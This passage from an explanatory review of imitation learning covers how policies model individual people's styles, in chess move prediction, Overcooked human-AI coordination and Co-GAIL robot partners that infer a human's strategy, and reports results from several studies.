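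GSD therefore learns a measure $f$, between 0 and 1, of how relevant a situation is to the task. Training pushes $f$ to be high where all demonstrators go and throughout the regions where they differ. When the policy moves from one pair of state and action to the next, the inferred code $\mu$ may change by at most

$$\lVert \mu(s,a) - \mu(s',a') \rVert \le \lambda\, d\, f(s',a'),$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two pairs and $\lambda$ is a constant. If the move leads somewhere irrelevant, the code can hardly change, so the policy gains nothing by going there just to be different. The full method applies this limit mainly to moves that start somewhere relevant.

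To test it, Sreeramdass and colleagues used three simulated tasks in which scripted experts differed in one number: a robot's running speed, the headway at which a car overtakes, or the place where an arm puts an object. They divided the range of each number into five equal intervals:

| Test | Intervals with demonstrations | Intervals tested |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | 1, 3 and 5 | 2 and 4 |
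| Extrapolation | 2 and 4 | 1 and 5 |

If headways ran from zero to five seconds, the policy would be trained only on headways of one to two and three to four seconds, and the extrapolation test would use targets under one second and over four. The experimenters randomly sampled up to 50 codes, ran the policy with each, and measured how close the best run came to the target.

GSD's error on these new behaviours was about 21% lower on average than that of the four baselines. With 50 codes, it beat the next best method by 18.3% at interpolation and 24.6% at extrapolation. It had no clear advantage at interpolating running speeds, perhaps because the robot's gait changes a lot with speed.

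These results show that the policy has often already learned the right behaviour, but not that it could identify that behaviour by watching a new person, because the experimenters knew the target and measured every run. Fifty trial runs would also be a lot to ask of a real operator, and one number usually can't describe how people differ.

### How much do personal records help in chess?

Chess offers far more data about individuals than robotics does. Researchers usually start with a *population model*, which predicts what typical players would do, then adapt it to one player. They usually score the model by the share of moves it predicts exactly.

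The first individual models, in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020), predicted a player's moves 4 to 5 percentage points more accurately than the best population model. But they needed about 5,000 games per player, and adapting the model to 1,000 games made it worse. Fewer than 1% of players on the chess site Lichess have played 5,000 games.

Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, cut the number of games required to 20. They first train the population model on frequent players from every level, who serve as *prototypes*. Each prototype has an embedding, a list of numbers that adjusts the model's predictions. For a new player, another network finds the most similar prototypes and averages their embeddings, weighted by similarity. The learner then adjusts only that average to fit the new player's games. The prototypes thus act much like a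 prior that the adjustment updates.

They tested this on 110 players left out of training:

| Games from the new player | Population model | Adapted directly | Adapted from prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 51.46% | 51.89% | 53.22% |
| 50 | 51.46% | 51.93% | 53.34% |
| 200 | 51.46% | 51.96% | 53.48% |
| 500 | 51.46% | 51.95% | 53.65% |

Most of the improvement came from the first 20 games. With 20 games, adjusting the whole network was worse than adjusting only the embedding (52.97%), but with 500 games it was slightly better (53.95%). With more data from a new person, a model can rely less on what it learned from other people's data.

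In *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*, Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025) learned embeddings for 47,864 chess players, which raised move-prediction accuracy from 54.4% to 59.0%. The unadapted model was given the board but not the player's rating, so some of this gain may come from learning how strong each player is. The same method raised accuracy from 53.1% to 56.1% in Rocket League, a video game in which players steer cars to hit a ball. Omi and colleagues also split each player's games into groups and learned an embedding from each group. Embeddings from the same player were much more alike than those from different players, so the differences between players are fairly stable.

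The newest results are more modest. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) adapted a model to the first few moves of players it had never seen. Prediction error was 0.79% higher than with no personal data after 10 moves, about equal after 60 moves (roughly two games), and 0.94% lower after 500. This fits the simple formula, in which copying a person does harm until there is enough data to average out their inconsistency.

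Starting from the average embedding of players with similar ratings removed the early loss and reduced error by 0.81% before the model had received any of the player's moves. But these embeddings also contained much more information about ratings, so part of that gain reflects skill level. Among players rated above 2500, personal embeddings did not change the share of moves predicted exactly, which stayed at 62.8%. Carlson concludes that style is a preference among reasonable moves, and that it changes the probabilities of those moves more often than it changes which move is most likely.

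In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) adapted a model to 16 chess champions, but its accuracy in predicting their moves rose only from 45.0% to 45.5%. They argue that exact prediction is a poor measure of style because a player may choose a different move in the same position on another day. When they added a short search for good moves, accuracy fell to 26.3%, but the overall pattern of moves became more like each champion's. They caution that this may be only because the search smoothed out the pattern.

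Better population models can help as much as personal data. *Chessformer* (2026) introduces Maia-3, which predicts moves from the position and both players' ratings. In Carlson's comparison, it predicted 54.6% of moves by players rated 1500 to 1800, compared with 51.3% for its predecessor. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) reports that a model that also receives the players' clock times is 1.34 percentage points more accurate than Maia-3, and 4.92 points more accurate when players are nearly out of time. The two models differ in other ways, but scrambling the changing clock information removed most of the advantage under time pressure, so some of what looks like personal inconsistency is evidently a response to the clock.

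In *Amadeus*, Hanna (2026) tested whether a model of a person still holds when that person meets someone new. Hanna modelled eight elite players using only their games against players outside the group, then made the models play one another and compared the results with the 1,609 real games between the eight. One method of adapting the models mainly brought their wins, draws and losses closer to those in the real games, and another brought their openings closer. With the second method, the models matched the real openings better when each was labelled with the correct player's name than under any of the 40,319 other ways of assigning the names. Some of a player's strategy therefore carries over to new opponents, although the models reproduced the real games only in part.

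### Partners that trained with the wrong people

Unlike chess opponents, cooks in Overcooked need to cooperate. Two players can't stand on the same square, so they need compatible habits. An agent that trains with copies of itself may learn to always walk clockwise around a counter. It then works well with another copy but blocks anyone who walks the other way.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and Ho, 2019) found that such agents scored very well when paired with themselves. When paired with a model of human play, they scored much worse than agents designed to work with that model. The gap was smaller with real people, perhaps because they could adapt to an awkward partner and the model couldn't. The agents designed to work with the human model gained mainly by adapting to the person.

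Fictitious Co-Play (Strouse et al., 2021) trains an agent with a pool of varied artificial partners, and the study found that this also helped the agent work with real people. But the pool may not include some of the ways people behave. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and makes only tomato soup. An agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless. Its partners had all been trained to score well, so none had a preference that lowered the score, and adding more partners of the same kind wouldn't have helped.

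CoMeDi, the method in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), trains an agent to handle deliberately different conventions. In a test with 25 people in a ring-shaped kitchen, this agent was the only one of four to beat 3.25, the average score with an expert human partner. In 2,349 (47%) of the 5,000 situations the agent met while playing with people in this kitchen, one of the known conventions was more than 50% likely. In the rest, no convention was that likely, so the agent's success probably came partly from practising in a wide range of situations.

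Later studies have also tested agents with real people, but often briefly. *CooT* (2025) describes an agent that adapts to its partner from what it has observed so far, without further training. Each participant played one game with each of seven agents in each of three kitchens. The 2026 study with 73 participants likewise gave each kind of partner one round. An agent that needs several games to recognise a strategy would do badly in such tests, even if it became the best partner after a week.

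### Inferring a strategy during the task

In *Co-GAIL*, Wang, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2021) built a robot partner that updates its estimate of the person's strategy at every step. They recorded pairs of people doing a joint task, then trained a single policy to control both partners. A two-number code represents the human partner's strategy. During training, the policy imitates the recorded pairs while a recognition network learns to infer the code from recent states and the person's last action.

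Like InfoGAIL, Co-GAIL rewards the policy for behaviour that reveals the code. It also penalises the policy for failing to reconstruct a recorded person's action from the inferred code. Without this penalty, the network could give a rare strategy the same code as a common one. When the robot works with a real person, it uses only its own half of the policy, without the simulated partner.

Wang and colleagues tested it in a treasure-hunt game, a simulated handover of an object, and a simulated task of putting an object in a drawer. Four people each did 20 trials with every method, in random order and without knowing which one controlled the robot. Their average success rates were:

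| Method | Treasure hunt | Handover | Drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning of the robot's part | 62.5% | 28.8% | 10.0% |
| Joint training without a strategy code | 52.5% | 32.5% | 28.8% |
| Joint training with a code | 63.8% | 58.8% | 41.3% |
| Co-GAIL | 88.8% | 72.5% | 61.3% |

The most useful result for transfer is how much success varied between people, which averages hide. In the handover task, the simpler method, joint training with a code, succeeded between 25% and 90% of the time, depending on the person, while Co-GAIL succeeded between 70% and 75% of the time with everyone. The simpler method did better than Co-GAIL with the person at 90% because this person happened to hand the object over in the small area that the method had learned.

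Two people recorded the demonstrations for each task, so at least two of the four testers had not recorded any for that task. But four is a very small group, and the researchers encouraged the testers to move in similar ways within each round to keep the comparison fair.

In the same experiment, a team that relied on simulated partners to compare methods would have chosen the wrong one. Joint training without a code completed 99.2% of handovers with its own simulated human but only 23.7% with recordings of real people it hadn't seen, while Co-GAIL completed 81.2% and 43.9%. Recordings can instead underestimate a method's performance, because a recorded hand doesn't wait for a slow robot. This may be why Co-GAIL did better with live people than with the recordings.

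### When people respond to the policy

The discussion so far assumes that the person's strategy is fixed, but people often change strategy when a partner behaves oddly. A policy that has collected a lot of evidence can then be slow to adjust. Suppose a driver acts like a typical close follower ten times, accelerating at 0.5 m/s², and then switches to following at a distance. In the earlier Bayesian calculation, the policy needs ten typical distant-following actions just to return to even odds between the two strategies.

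Allowing for change solves most of this problem. If the policy assumes a 5% chance that the driver switches style before each action, it never starts a step with more than 95% confidence in any one style. After the driver's first action in the new style, the probability it assigns to the close follower falls to 69%, and after the second to 22%. But it can never become fully confident about a consistent driver. Co-GAIL similarly drops older evidence, because its recognition network uses only recent history.

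Adapting quickly can also cause trouble if both partners do it. When two people meet in a corridor and both step aside, they block each other again. If each switches sides only half of the time, each attempt has a 50% chance of clearing the way because exactly one person moves. A robot that keeps to its side for a moment is predictable, so the person can adapt to it.

A wrong early guess can also change the driver's behavior in a way that seems to confirm it. Suppose the policy infers from one gentle touch of the brake that a driver likes distance, and begins to hold the car back. The driver may press the accelerator harder for a while, then give up and accept the larger gap. The recordings then look like those of a driver who prefers to follow at a distance, and the policy's confidence in the wrong guess rises. To avoid this, a policy has to learn how people respond to it, which is why Co-GAIL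 trains its simulated human and robot together.
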